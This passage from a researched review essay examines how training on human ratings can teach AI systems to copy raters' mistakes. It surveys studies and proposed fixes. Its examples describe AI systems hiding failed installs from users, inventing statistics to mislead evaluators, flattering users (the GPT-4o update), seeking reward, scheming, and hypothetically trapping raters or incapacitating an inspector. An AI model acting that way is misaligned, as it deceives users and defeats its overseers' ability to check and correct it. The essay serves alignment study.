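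Students could do well on the dataset they were trained on and much less well on another. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on that data but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. Another student did very well on its own dataset but slightly worse than its supervisor on a different one. Le and colleagues think that fine-tuning moves the student's internal features toward whatever is peculiar to its dataset. Keeping those features close to their pretrained values often, but not always, improved transfer, which supports this explanation.

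A student can therefore beat its supervisor without having learned the intended function, since it may have learned the habits of one dataset more accurately. The study also shows that the recovered share of the performance gap is a fragile measure. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap, which is possible only when the supervisor and the ceiling model are almost equally accurate, so that a small gain is divided by an even smaller gap.

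*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of where a reward model's rankings differ from its human raters' choices. It used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs and two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant, each with 435 million parameters. The model that had not trained on this dataset ranked the answer that people preferred higher in 57% of the pairs, and the model that had trained on it did so in 74%.

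The second model therefore still ranked the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs it had trained on. In 18% of all pairs, it had made the same error before the training. In the other 8%, the earlier model had matched the human choice and the later one did not. The paper's abstract links the 26% to pairs in which an AI labeler disagreed with the human choice, but its body and results give it as a share of the whole dataset.

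The model's failure to reproduce a quarter of its labels doesn't necessarily count against the fifth premise, because even a perfect model of the raters would miss many labels. If raters choose the less popular of two answers 26% of the time on average, a model that always predicts the more popular one will disagree with 26% of the labels. The raters' choices probably had a large random component, since many of the pairs in this dataset were so similar that the researchers often couldn't tell them apart.

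Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It had no preference in 73% of the pairs. When it did have one, it agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked wrongly both times.

The published figures suggest that the trained reward model followed the human label in about 86% of the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo agreed with that label and about 46% of those where it disagreed. This estimate assumes that GPT-4 Turbo had a preference equally often in every group of pairs. On that assumption, the reward model reproduced nearly half of the labels that GPT-4 Turbo, as an independent judge, considered wrong.

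That result is mixed evidence for the argument, and it is hard to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments are not the truth, and they may share biases with the reward model because both models learned from similar text. The study also doesn't separate the raters' systematic mistakes from their random ones, so the reward model may have ignored only the random ones, as the argument predicts. The reward model, with 435 million parameters, may also have been too small to represent what its raters found persuasive.

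Revel and colleagues also estimated how much each of 19 features added to a reward, holding the others fixed. Training on the preference data raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points, so the model learned something the designers wanted. The effect of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, but eloquence still earned a reward. When another model rewrote a small sample of the answers in a different tone while keeping their meaning, the reward model's agreement with people dropped from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive the text sounded were the only significant cause.

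In this case the preference for eloquence came from earlier training, and people's choices reduced it. The preference models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also rewarded features such as length and flattery more than people did. These results only weakly support the claim that training finds the rater function itself, because a reward model can pick up a superficial bias without accurately modeling its raters.

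### Correct activations and wrong answers

A model that gives the rater's wrong answer may still represent the right one, as Mallen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones.

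In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the truth even when the model's answer was Bob's. The model's own outputs ranked true statements above false ones less reliably with Bob in the prompt than without him. The best probe closed 89% of that difference, and 75% on questions harder than those it had trained on.

Burns and colleagues found something similar with ordinary weak labels. On a group of text tasks, a linear probe trained with correct labels on a base model's activations was 72% accurate, and full fine-tuning with correct labels reached 82%. When they first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's partly wrong labels and then trained a probe with correct ones, the probe reached 78%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier for a linear probe to recover, although the model's own answers reproduced some of the labels' errors.

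A reward model that gives the false date for the town bridge a higher score may therefore still contain the information that the date is wrong. But the reward comes from the output, so a policy trained against the model will be rewarded for the false date whatever the middle layers represent.

The quirky models may also retain more knowledge of the truth than models trained on preference labels would. Their training included many prompts without Bob, where they had to answer correctly the same kind of question that Bob got wrong. Preference training has no equivalent for the pairs that the rater can't check. The model must still represent accuracy to fit the 99,000 pairs that the rater judges correctly, but it can fit the labels without working out who is right about the town archive.

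## What happens when a system is optimized for rater approval

In the running example, the rater's mistakes affect 1% of the comparisons. A reward model that copied those mistakes would still pick the accurate answer 99 times in 100 if it only judged answers from a similar collection. But developers use the reward model to train a policy, and the policy produces the answers that the reward model scores. Training moves the policy toward answers with high scores, and answers that raters overrate score higher than they deserve.

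### How a rare mistake becomes the usual answer

Suppose users ask when the town bridge opened. The starting policy answers accurately 89% of the time, makes a mistake the rater would catch 10% of the time, and gives an exact but false date that the rater can't check 1% of the time. A reward model that has learned to predict the rater's preferences might score the accurate answer 0, the catchable mistake −4.6 and the false date +4.6, since a gap of 4.6 points corresponds to a 99% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring answer.

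The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy is based on KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the exact form of the best policy under this penalty. That policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

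| Policy | Accurate answer | Mistake the rater catches | False date she can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Best policy with β = 1 | 47% | 0.05% | 53% |
| Best policy with β = 0.5 | 1% | almost 0% | 99% |

The mistakes the rater can catch almost disappear, while the total share of wrong answers rises from 11% to 53% and then to 99%. If the developers judged progress by her complaints, they would think they had nearly solved the problem.

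Real training only approximates this optimum, and raters might become suspicious of a policy that always gives an exact date. But the mistake can also spread beyond the example's 1,000 uncheckable pairs, which came from questions where the answer happened to depend on an obscure fact. A policy can add an obscure fact to almost any answer, including answers to questions that raters used to judge correctly.

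In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre described training on human ratings as adverse selection. Training penalizes the misrepresentations that raters catch and reinforces the ones they miss, so misrepresentation that began by accident becomes more sophisticated. Tyre first thought that fixed feedback might avoid the problem. People would score a set of written descriptions once, and whatever produced the descriptions would never receive the ratings. Tyre later decided that this only moved the problem to the resulting reward model, because a system trained against that model would exploit it as it would have exploited the people.

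### Why being slightly wrong is different from being very wrong somewhere

Tyre still didn't see why this would be a catastrophe, rather than a loss of some value in the places where the reward model is wrong. Wentworth replied that "bias" misleadingly suggests ratings that are only slightly off. He thinks people's ratings are "spectacularly far off" from what they want in many situations. In his view, a reward model can safely be slightly wrong if it is approximately right everywhere.

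If an answer's score never differs from its true value by more than C, the highest-scoring answer is at most 2C worse than the best one, however hard the system optimizes. Let A be the highest-scoring answer and B the best one. A's value is at least its score minus C. A's score is at least as high as B's, which is at least B's value minus C. A's value is therefore at least B's value minus 2C.

A reward model with lower average error can lead to worse results when optimized. If a model rates every answer half a point too high or too low, optimizing it loses at most one point. If another model is exactly right on 99% of answers and 10 points too high on the rest, its average error is only 0.1 points, but optimizing it can lose up to 10 points because optimization favors the overrated answers.

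Wentworth allowed an exception for answers that are terrible and also score terribly. Large scoring errors on these answers sometimes don't matter, because optimization tends to avoid them.

Tyre doubted that the trouble always comes from unusual cases. At 20, Tyre decided to read as many pages per day as possible and ended up reading lighter books. To Tyre, the metric seemed to have captured the goal imperfectly, rather than failed to generalize to easy books. The two descriptions may be compatible. Page counts could have tracked learning fairly well among the books Tyre was already reading, then failed on the books that counting pages encouraged.

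Tyre also suggested that some errors don't matter. If a system trained on Tyre's trillion happy examples preferred happy people who exist as computer emulations, Tyre would accept that. Tyre would be horrified if it preferred beings that went through the motions of having fun with no conscious experience. Enough examples might determine the learned concept in every respect that matters, leaving only unimportant details undetermined. But more examples would not correct the raters' misjudgments.

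### When a wrong score still leads to good answers

In a comment on the dialogue, Kwa objected that optimizing a flawed score can still produce unlimited value. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Kwa and Drake Thomas studied when this happens by modeling the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is error.

Suppose the score is the sum of an answer's true value V and an error X, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. An answer that scores 10 then has a true value of 2 on average, and the other 8 points are error. At a score of 100 the average true value is 20, so value still rises with the score even though most of the score is error.

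The result depends on how often extreme errors occur. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as people's heights, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as wealth. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of value and sufficiently heavier-tailed than the value, answers chosen for their extremely high scores are on average no better than answers chosen at random. This is because such a score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a very good answer.

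The penalty on KL divergence doesn't prevent this. Suppose the starting policy's error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises the average score by at least about 10 points, and its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.15. If instead one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average score still rises by at least about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. The penalty is then close to zero, even though the policy's other answers are no better than before.

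Actual reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly followed a roughly normal distribution, although one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences that scored unusually high on the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, and because the sequence was so improbable, the KL divergence would be more than 13. They could not search every sequence, so they don't rule out rare extreme scores.

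But independence is the less secure assumption, and Kwa and colleagues write that real training seems to violate it. A footnote shows that even a limited dependence between error and value can stop average value from growing as the required score rises. In its example, value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exactly right for every answer with a value below −1 or above 1. The answers in between have a random error that averages zero, so the score is unbiased at every level of value. As the required score rises, almost all the answers that reach it are mediocre ones with large errors. The footnote gives their average value in the limit as 0, though a direct calculation seems to give 1.

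The running example violates independence more badly, because the score is too high exactly when the answer is false. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same kind of dependence explains a 2023 result by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers the quality the scores are supposed to measure. Another reader commented on the dialogue that the formula U = V + X itself has a similar problem, because if a score matched true value in training partly by coincidence, the difference between them would not behave like noise added to value. Kwa replied that a model trained to approximate value matches it because of features in the data, but agreed that independence was a very strong assumption.

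### When raters see only part of what happened

A rater can also misjudge an answer because she doesn't see everything the system did. This matters most for agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or using other software. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a rater who sees only some of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the outcome with the higher expected value under that belief.

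Ordinary RLHF takes her choices as judgments of what happened. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore finds a policy that maximizes how good its work looks to her on average. Call this apparent value J_obs, and the real average value J. Lang and colleagues split the difference between them into two parts. The overestimation error E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overrates the policy's work, counting zero whenever she doesn't overrate it. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same for underrating. It follows that

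J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

Moving from the policy that is really best to the one that looks best to the rater raises J_obs and lowers J, assuming that neither policy is best by the other's standard. The difference J_obs − J equals E⁺ − E⁻, so overrating (E⁺) must rise, underrating (E⁻) must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation, because the policy looks better partly by causing the rater to overrate it. They call the second overjustification, because the policy sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated. Their theorem states that a policy optimized for rater approval must show at least one of the two.

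In one of their examples, an agent can try to install software. If the ordinary command fails, the user sees an error message, and this outcome is worth −5. The agent can also use a version of the command that discards error messages. A hidden failure is really worth −6, since the user would rather know. Not trying at all is worth 0 and also produces no message, so when the log shows no error, the user has to guess whether the installation failed or was never attempted.

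Suppose the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure. She then values the silent log at −3, which is better than the −5 she gives a visible error, so training teaches the agent to discard error messages. Training would favor showing the error only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. In simulations, the agent's behavior changed at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

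More trust doesn't solve the problem either. In a second example, a successful installation is worth 5 and prints nothing, while a failure is worth −1 and prints an error. The agent can also print a long log that proves success, but the log annoys the user and reduces the value to 4. The installation succeeds 90% of the time, and d is the user's confidence that silence means success. To the user, skipping the installation looks worth 5d on average. Installing quietly looks worth 0.9 × 5d − 0.1, which is always less, and installing with the long log looks worth 3.5. If d is above 70%, the agent learns to skip the installation and let her assume that it worked. If d is below 70%, it learns to print the long log. It never learns to install quietly at any level of trust, although that is the best choice, with an actual average value of 4.4.

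The theorem doesn't quantify the errors, and it assumes that the rater judges without knowing the policy. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, J_obs would equal J, because she would interpret a silent log correctly. Real raters could learn some of the agent's behavior over time, but they would first have to discover the hidden failures. Lang and colleagues argue that the same analysis applies to direct preference optimization, so removing the separate reward model wouldn't help.

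### Models that became more convincing without becoming more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on human evaluators in two tasks. In the first, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice between two options. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. The researchers knew the right answers, but the training reward did not depend on them directly.

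The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on human evaluations of arguments about such passages, and the other on the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This reward matched human judgments nearly as closely as the evaluators matched each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

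After the models were trained, 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judged their work on 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced it. The readers had three minutes per question, the programmers had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
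|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that both the original and the trained model got wrong, so it isolates how convincing the mistakes were. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

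Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more mistakes when judging the trained model's output. The programmers spent slightly longer on its programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, and the readers used the full three minutes for both models.

The trained models' output suited the checks that evaluators relied on. The original question-answering model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, sometimes arguing for one option and ending with the other. The trained model argued more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented economic statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason to agree. The trained programming model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to check by reading. Evaluators had to rely on their own three to five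 tests, and the programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the dataset's full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but tended to fail the first test an evaluator tried.

The evaluators wrote these tests after training, so the model could not have memorized them. It had learned to write programs that would pass the kind of checks people do. Experiments on length and flattery showed that reward models often differ from their raters in ways the raters would notice. But here, the models exploited flaws that real people shared.

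Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the human-like reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading behavior.

None of this requires the model to know it is wrong. Training may have reinforced whichever wrong arguments were most convincing. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it (a score of 99.3%, where 50% is chance). On their own model, it did little better than chance. The method builds its probe from an assistant's "yes" and "no" answers to whether it is a helpful AI, not from right and wrong solutions to the task, so we can't infer from its failure whether the correct answer was still recoverable from the network's activations.

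The models were small even by 2024 standards, and the experiment covered only two kinds of task. Evaluators with more time or expertise might have caught more mistakes, though a stronger model could also make subtler ones.

### A model that flattered its users

Something similar happened in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

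The GPT-4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's first statement, which acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer at the moment, and people may feel good about advice that they would reject the next day.

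The Decoder reports that neither OpenAI's usual evaluations nor its small user tests showed a problem, though some experts had been concerned about the model's style. OpenAI had no test for excessive friendliness. Small user tests also measure approval, so they are unlikely to reveal that a model is winning approval in the wrong way.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it involves several changes at once. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, strengthened the effect. The case shows how quickly changing the balance between signals can alter a model's behavior. It doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed, or that a reward learned from people always leads to flattery, since the main signal had been holding flattery back.

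### Whether a system that earns approval aims at approval

Neither the GPT-4o case nor the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that a model was trying to win approval. A policy can learn habits that raters reward without representing raters at all. A policy that aims at approval would give the same answers in training, but it might act very differently if it found a new way to get approval.

Wentworth distinguishes having a concept from aiming at it. A system has the concept of happiness if it can reason with it, for instance to predict what will make someone happy. It aims at happiness if an internal planning process uses the concept as its goal and controls the system's behavior. He expects a capable system to have a roughly human concept of happiness but to aim at the ratings, since training favors the ratings wherever they differ from happiness.

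After deployment, such a system could have far more ways to pursue rater approval. If it had learned to seek approval from a person looking at a few snapshots of the world, it might perfect what appears in the snapshots and neglect the rest. If it had learned to seek approval from the actual raters in their building, it might lock them in suits that force their fingers onto the thumbs-up button.

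Tyre expected training to penalize such behavior severely, including in simulations where the system had a chance to trap simulated raters. Wentworth answered that the penalty could reinforce the wrong reasoning. A system with a detailed model of its training would know that the real raters were outside the simulation and would disapprove, so it would leave the simulated ones alone. Training would then reinforce that reasoning, which in the real world would favor trapping the raters. The argument requires only that the system have an accurate picture of where its ratings come from, not that it plan ahead or deceive anyone during training.

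Tyre's remaining hope was that the system would generalize a moderate amount. A system trained not to stab, shoot or freeze people should learn something like "don't violate people's bodily autonomy". If it learned less than that, it might avoid stabbing people with one kind of knife and still use another. If it learned more, it might use all these cases to predict what raters penalize and disregard the people. Safety would then depend on stopping training between these two outcomes.

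Wentworth doubted that a very capable system would stop there. He distinguished built-in urges from planning with a model of the world, and argued that a system is general roughly to the extent that it relies on planning. Tyre was not convinced, since GPT-4 seemed fairly general and was probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Tyre also pointed out that evolution gave people a strong drive for status, which they pursue through careers that didn't exist when the drive evolved. This example supports parts of both positions. Selection can make a creature pursue an abstract concept flexibly, but status was not what natural selection was rewarding.

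In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, made a case similar to Wentworth's. She argued that when raters sometimes reward a false impression, a model that understands its training and does whatever earns the highest rating will outperform an honest one. Penalizing the deceptions that raters catch may then teach the model to avoid getting caught.

Alex Turner argued the same year that reward is not the optimization target. On his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and this process doesn't require the system to represent reward, let alone want it. A child praised for tidying may become tidy without caring much about praise. In Wentworth's summary of the most hopeful version of Turner's view, the system forms the intended concept of happiness and, by luck in how training shapes its goals, aims at that concept rather than at the ratings.

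Turner shows that a goal doesn't follow automatically from a training signal, but the pressure that Cotra and Wentworth describe remains. If a computation that pursues approval gets higher ratings than one that pursues happiness, the signal strengthens the approval-seeking one more. This matters only if both computations are present and training lasts long enough to separate them. One commenter on the dialogue found Turner's arguments convincing for systems like ChatGPT, which learn mostly by imitation and get feedback on individual actions, but not for systems that find and combine large amounts of new information on their own.

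### Different motives behind the same training behavior

The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, can be used to compare these possibilities. It traces how a motive affects the answer, how the answer affects the reward, and how the reward affects whether training keeps the motive and lets it influence the deployed system. Motives are more likely to remain at the end of training if the actions they cause lead training to keep them. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later Redwood Research post that develops the model, groups the motives that survive about equally well this way into three families.

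| What drives the system | Answer about the town bridge in training | If developers truthfully offer it control of its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| It aims at reward, or at something close to it | The exact, false date | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| It has another long-term goal and seeks reward to reach deployment | The exact, false date | Probably declines, because accepting might cost it deployment |
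| It has a collection of habits that training rewarded, such as giving exact dates | The exact, false date | Has no particular reason to accept |

Training behavior alone isn't enough to tell which row describes a system. The table leaves out systems that aim only at accuracy, because they would earn less reward on this question.

Redwood Research gives some reasons to expect one row over another. The first two families have an advantage because training reinforces general motives in more situations than it reinforces piecemeal habits. A system in the second family also has to check whether seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If training never exercises that check, it may weaken and disappear, leaving a system that simply seeks reward. But systems in the first family might have different aims, such as the reward for a whole task, the reinforcement that one action receives, or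 influence over the deployed system. Redwood Research considers such motives plausible but far from certain to arise, and reports signs of reward-seeking in some current models.

Redwood Research calls the offer in the table's last column an honest test. Developers would give the system real control over its training in an isolated environment and see what it did. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it knows developers may then refuse to deploy it. But it might suspect a trick. If developers trained away every system that accepted, they might end up with systems that had learned to distrust such offers, or with systems that seek influence and are willing to give up reward to keep it.

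Habits carry a smaller risk than a goal of earning approval. A system that merely has a habit of giving exact dates will mislead people about bridges, but developers could find the pattern by checking its answers against the archive. The system would not seek out new ways to earn approval. Many examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its scoring, would look the same whether they came from habits or from a goal of scoring well, so counting them does little to show which kind of system the developers have.

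One of the two people who proposed the model has since acknowledged that it leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives, an effect that could matter more than selection in training. He expects motives to keep changing after deployment, especially as systems gain better memory and more control over how they learn.

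## Changing the labels or the training so that the intended function can win

In the running example, a 100-bit rule that predicts the rater's mistakes saves the model about 8,080 bits. Removing wrong labels reduces that saving, but developers would have to remove nearly all of them, because in a set of 100,000 comparisons, seven mistakes that follow the rule are enough to offset its 100 bits. Developers could also add labels that the rater function gets wrong, or look for labels that don't come from the rater.

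### Reducing the number of wrong labels

In an appendix to their vault report, Christiano and colleagues describe four ways to deal with human mistakes. All four target the premise that labels count against the intended function wherever it differs from the rater function. The appendix contains only reasoning about these ideas, with no experiments.

One idea is to make the training loss more forgiving. For each answer the reporter gives, the trainers generate an alternative answer. The reporter incurs a loss of 1 if its answer is unambiguously worse than the alternative, and 0 otherwise. It gains nothing by copying people's arbitrary habits, and an honest answer incurs no loss unless a person is confident that it is wrong. The drawback is that few answers are unambiguously bad. If the diamond turns out to be safe, it isn't obvious that a 10% forecast of safety was unambiguously worse than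 a 90% one. The appendix suggests drawing many answers from the reporter and estimating its probabilities from those.

The equivalent for preference labels would be to keep only the comparisons the rater feels sure about. For the town bridge, this works only if she realizes she can't judge the answers. Suppose she feels sure about just 50 of the 1,000 uncheckable pairs. The accuracy model loses about 620 bits on those 50 wrong labels, so the 100-bit rule is still worth learning. Real raters may well feel sure too often, since the crowdworkers Hosking and colleagues studied missed the most errors in the most authoritative-sounding answers.

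An AI critic could make the rater less sure by pointing out ways her judgment might be wrong. In the bridge example, it might mention that the town's records disagree. Christiano and colleagues accept that such caveats may often leave people with no judgment, as long as enough confident cases remain to train on. They expect the task to be fairly easy for a system that can already predict both the truth and what people will conclude. But they think a sophisticated enough AI could make a person doubt anything, so they assume that developers have trained the critic with a method that prevents manipulation, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. If developers simply rewarded the critic for caveats that raters found convincing, the argument about rater approval would also apply to the critic.

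Dropping a wrong label removes evidence against the intended function without adding evidence for it. If the critic caught all 1,000 mistakes, the remaining 99,000 labels would fit both functions equally well, and which one the model learned would depend on its inductive bias.

The appendix also proposes learning from fewer labels. At the same 1% error rate, 1,000 comparisons contain only ten mistakes, and predicting them saves about 81 bits, less than the rule takes to describe. But a language model that already knows a lot about how people judge claims might need far fewer than 100 bits to add the rule. If it needed 20, predicting the mistakes would save that much after about 250 comparisons. The easiest ways to speed up learning may also favor the human simulator.

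The last proposal is to recheck or discard the few most influential labels. Developers would first collect situations where the human simulator and the honest reporter give different answers, and keep these out of the training set. They would then work out which training labels most affect the reporter's answers in those situations. Influence functions can estimate this by using the gradients of the loss to predict how a model would change without a particular example.

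The proposal assumes that the training method already favors the intended function on perfect data and that only a few bad labels cause the failure. In the running example, all 1,000 mistakes train the model toward the same rule, so removing any one of them hardly changes the model and none would stand out. Developers would have to measure the influence of the whole group, so they would already need to suspect that raters judge uncheckable claims badly.

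### Modeling the rater's mistakes

Developers can also try to estimate raters' mistakes and correct for them. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) uses a method from educational testing, in which each rater has an ability, each case has a difficulty, and a correct label becomes more likely the more ability exceeds difficulty. The paper fits these models without access to the correct labels. On all but one dataset, its estimates of raters' ability closely matched those from models fitted with correct labels, although its estimates of difficulty were less reliable. But comparing raters with one another reveals a careless rater much more easily than a mistake they all make. Developers could add a term for a shared bias, but they would need to know what the bias is. Christiano's 2015 objection and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof imply that this knowledge has to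 come from an assumption about people, because more labels can't supply it.

### Labels from someone who knows more

Another approach still relies on raters for every label but changes who they are. For example, labels from the person who operated the vault penalize a reporter that simulates the watchers.

The same idea helps a great deal in the running example. Suppose a researcher spends a day in the archive on each of 100 uncheckable pairs, and the developers discard the other 900. All 99,100 remaining labels then agree with the accuracy model, while a model that predicts the uninformed rater gets 100 of them wrong and needs about 1,140 extra bits to encode those errors. Discarding all 1,000 mistaken labels would only leave the two models tied, so the 100 researched labels do more for the intended function. If the developers kept the other 900 labels, the confident falsehood would win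 90% of the uncheckable pairs, and the model would still learn to prefer it.

The researched pairs also have to cover many subjects. If they were all about town archives, a model could learn to score answers by accuracy on that subject and by confidence on every other subject the rater can't check.

In the 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training on true correctness instead of a human-like reward made models much less misleading, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew the right answers.

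A rater who can't tell today whether a forecast is accurate or a repair will last may be able to tell next month. Waiting helps only if the outcome is visible and the system can't control what she sees. Christiano and colleagues consider having someone visit the vault and write a report, but they worry that in the worst case the AI system would incapacitate the visitor and write the report itself.

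A model can still learn to predict a rater who has better information, such as one who has spent a day in the archive, and it will then copy any mistakes she still makes. In the same way, a reporter can learn to simulate a very thorough watcher of the vault.

### Raters with AI assistants

Developers can't send a researcher to the archive for every question, so they may want AI systems to help raters. One hope is to divide a judgment that is too hard for a person into parts she can check. Debate is one version of this, and another is iterated amplification, which builds a stronger evaluator by giving a person AI help on the parts of a task.

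Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work and the assistants honestly explain whatever they have worked out. People could then understand new kinds of tampering, try them in the vault, and label the results correctly, so a reporter that relied on people's old understanding would lose in training.

The remaining difficulty is that training by gradient descent may find useful patterns with much less computation than an assistant needs to discover and explain the same facts. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second would take much more computation to train. If so, when computation is limited, the vault's AI could use facts that people and their assistants had not yet understood.

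They also consider a more speculative method, imitative generalization, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them make the best predictions. This might keep up with gradient descent, but the best picture could lack familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber". A person who adopted it would predict the video very well but not be able to say whether the diamond was safe.

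These are worst-case arguments about systems that know things people don't. With current systems, the more urgent question is whether an assistant removes a rater's systematic mistakes or replaces them with its own. Suppose an assistant is right about 900 of the 1,000 pairs the rater can't check, and she always follows it there. Suppose it is also wrong about 1% of the 99,000 pairs she can check, and she catches half of these errors. The number of wrong labels falls from 1,000 to 595, but every remaining mistake now comes from the assistant. If a single rule predicted them all, it would still save the model more than 5,000 bits.

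Whether the model can learn that rule depends on how much it has in common with the assistant. A model built from a similar language model may represent the assistant's mistakes more easily than a person's. But Burns and colleagues suspected that large models have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller ones, which would favor using a weaker assistant.

The 2026 evidence on this question is indirect. The leading AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested tended to err on the same pairs, so a second assistant would often miss what the first one missed. In another study already described, people who checked an AI system's annotations had a weak tendency to report too few errors. Both results suggest that some of an assistant's mistakes would end up in the labels. Assistance probably works best when it gives the rater something she can check, such as a copy of the page that records the bridge's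 opening. If it gives her only a verdict, her label depends on the assistant's accuracy.

### Training only on cases that raters judge well

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train systems on tasks that people can't grade reliably. One is to break the task into parts that people can grade. The other is to train on an easier task and trust that good performance will carry over. In the running example, the second approach would mean keeping only the 99,000 checkable pairs, which would again leave the two functions tied.

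Several experiments show that training on easy cases can work well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) found that a model given third-grade problems as examples did almost as well on college problems as a model given college problems. According to the paper, this would be useful because labels for hard cases are expensive and unreliable. Even people who have or are studying for a PhD can be wrong as often as 40% of the time on some hard science questions with objective answers.

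*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) studied competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. Models learned from worked solutions at levels 1 to 3 but had only the questions at levels 4 and 5. The study tested whether models that write solutions or models that evaluate them generalized better. According to *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), it showed that a reward model trained on easy problems can supervise training on hard ones. This is promising for preference training, because raters might need to judge only answers to easy problems.

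Other results are less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to chess puzzles with a difficulty rating of at most 1200. The models also improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but did poorly on the hardest ones. Puzzle ratings measure difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for models.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found only limited generalization between easy and hard problems in either direction. Training on harder problems often improved a model's performance on hard problems but left its performance on easy ones unchanged or worse. The results varied with the dataset and model family. The paper attributes the limits on generalization to the difficulty of the training problems rather than the model's overall capacity.

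Most of these experiments test whether an ability transfers to harder problems, without including cases where raters believe something false. In a mathematics benchmark, the right answer is usually also the one a careful rater would accept given enough time, so a model that does well on hard problems could have learned either function. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example in which the difference matters. A model trained to predict the results of alignment experiments might learn to predict whether an AI system will scheme (secretly work against its developers) after deployment. But the training gives information only about how systems behave in the experiments, where a scheming system might behave differently.

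### Labels from the model itself

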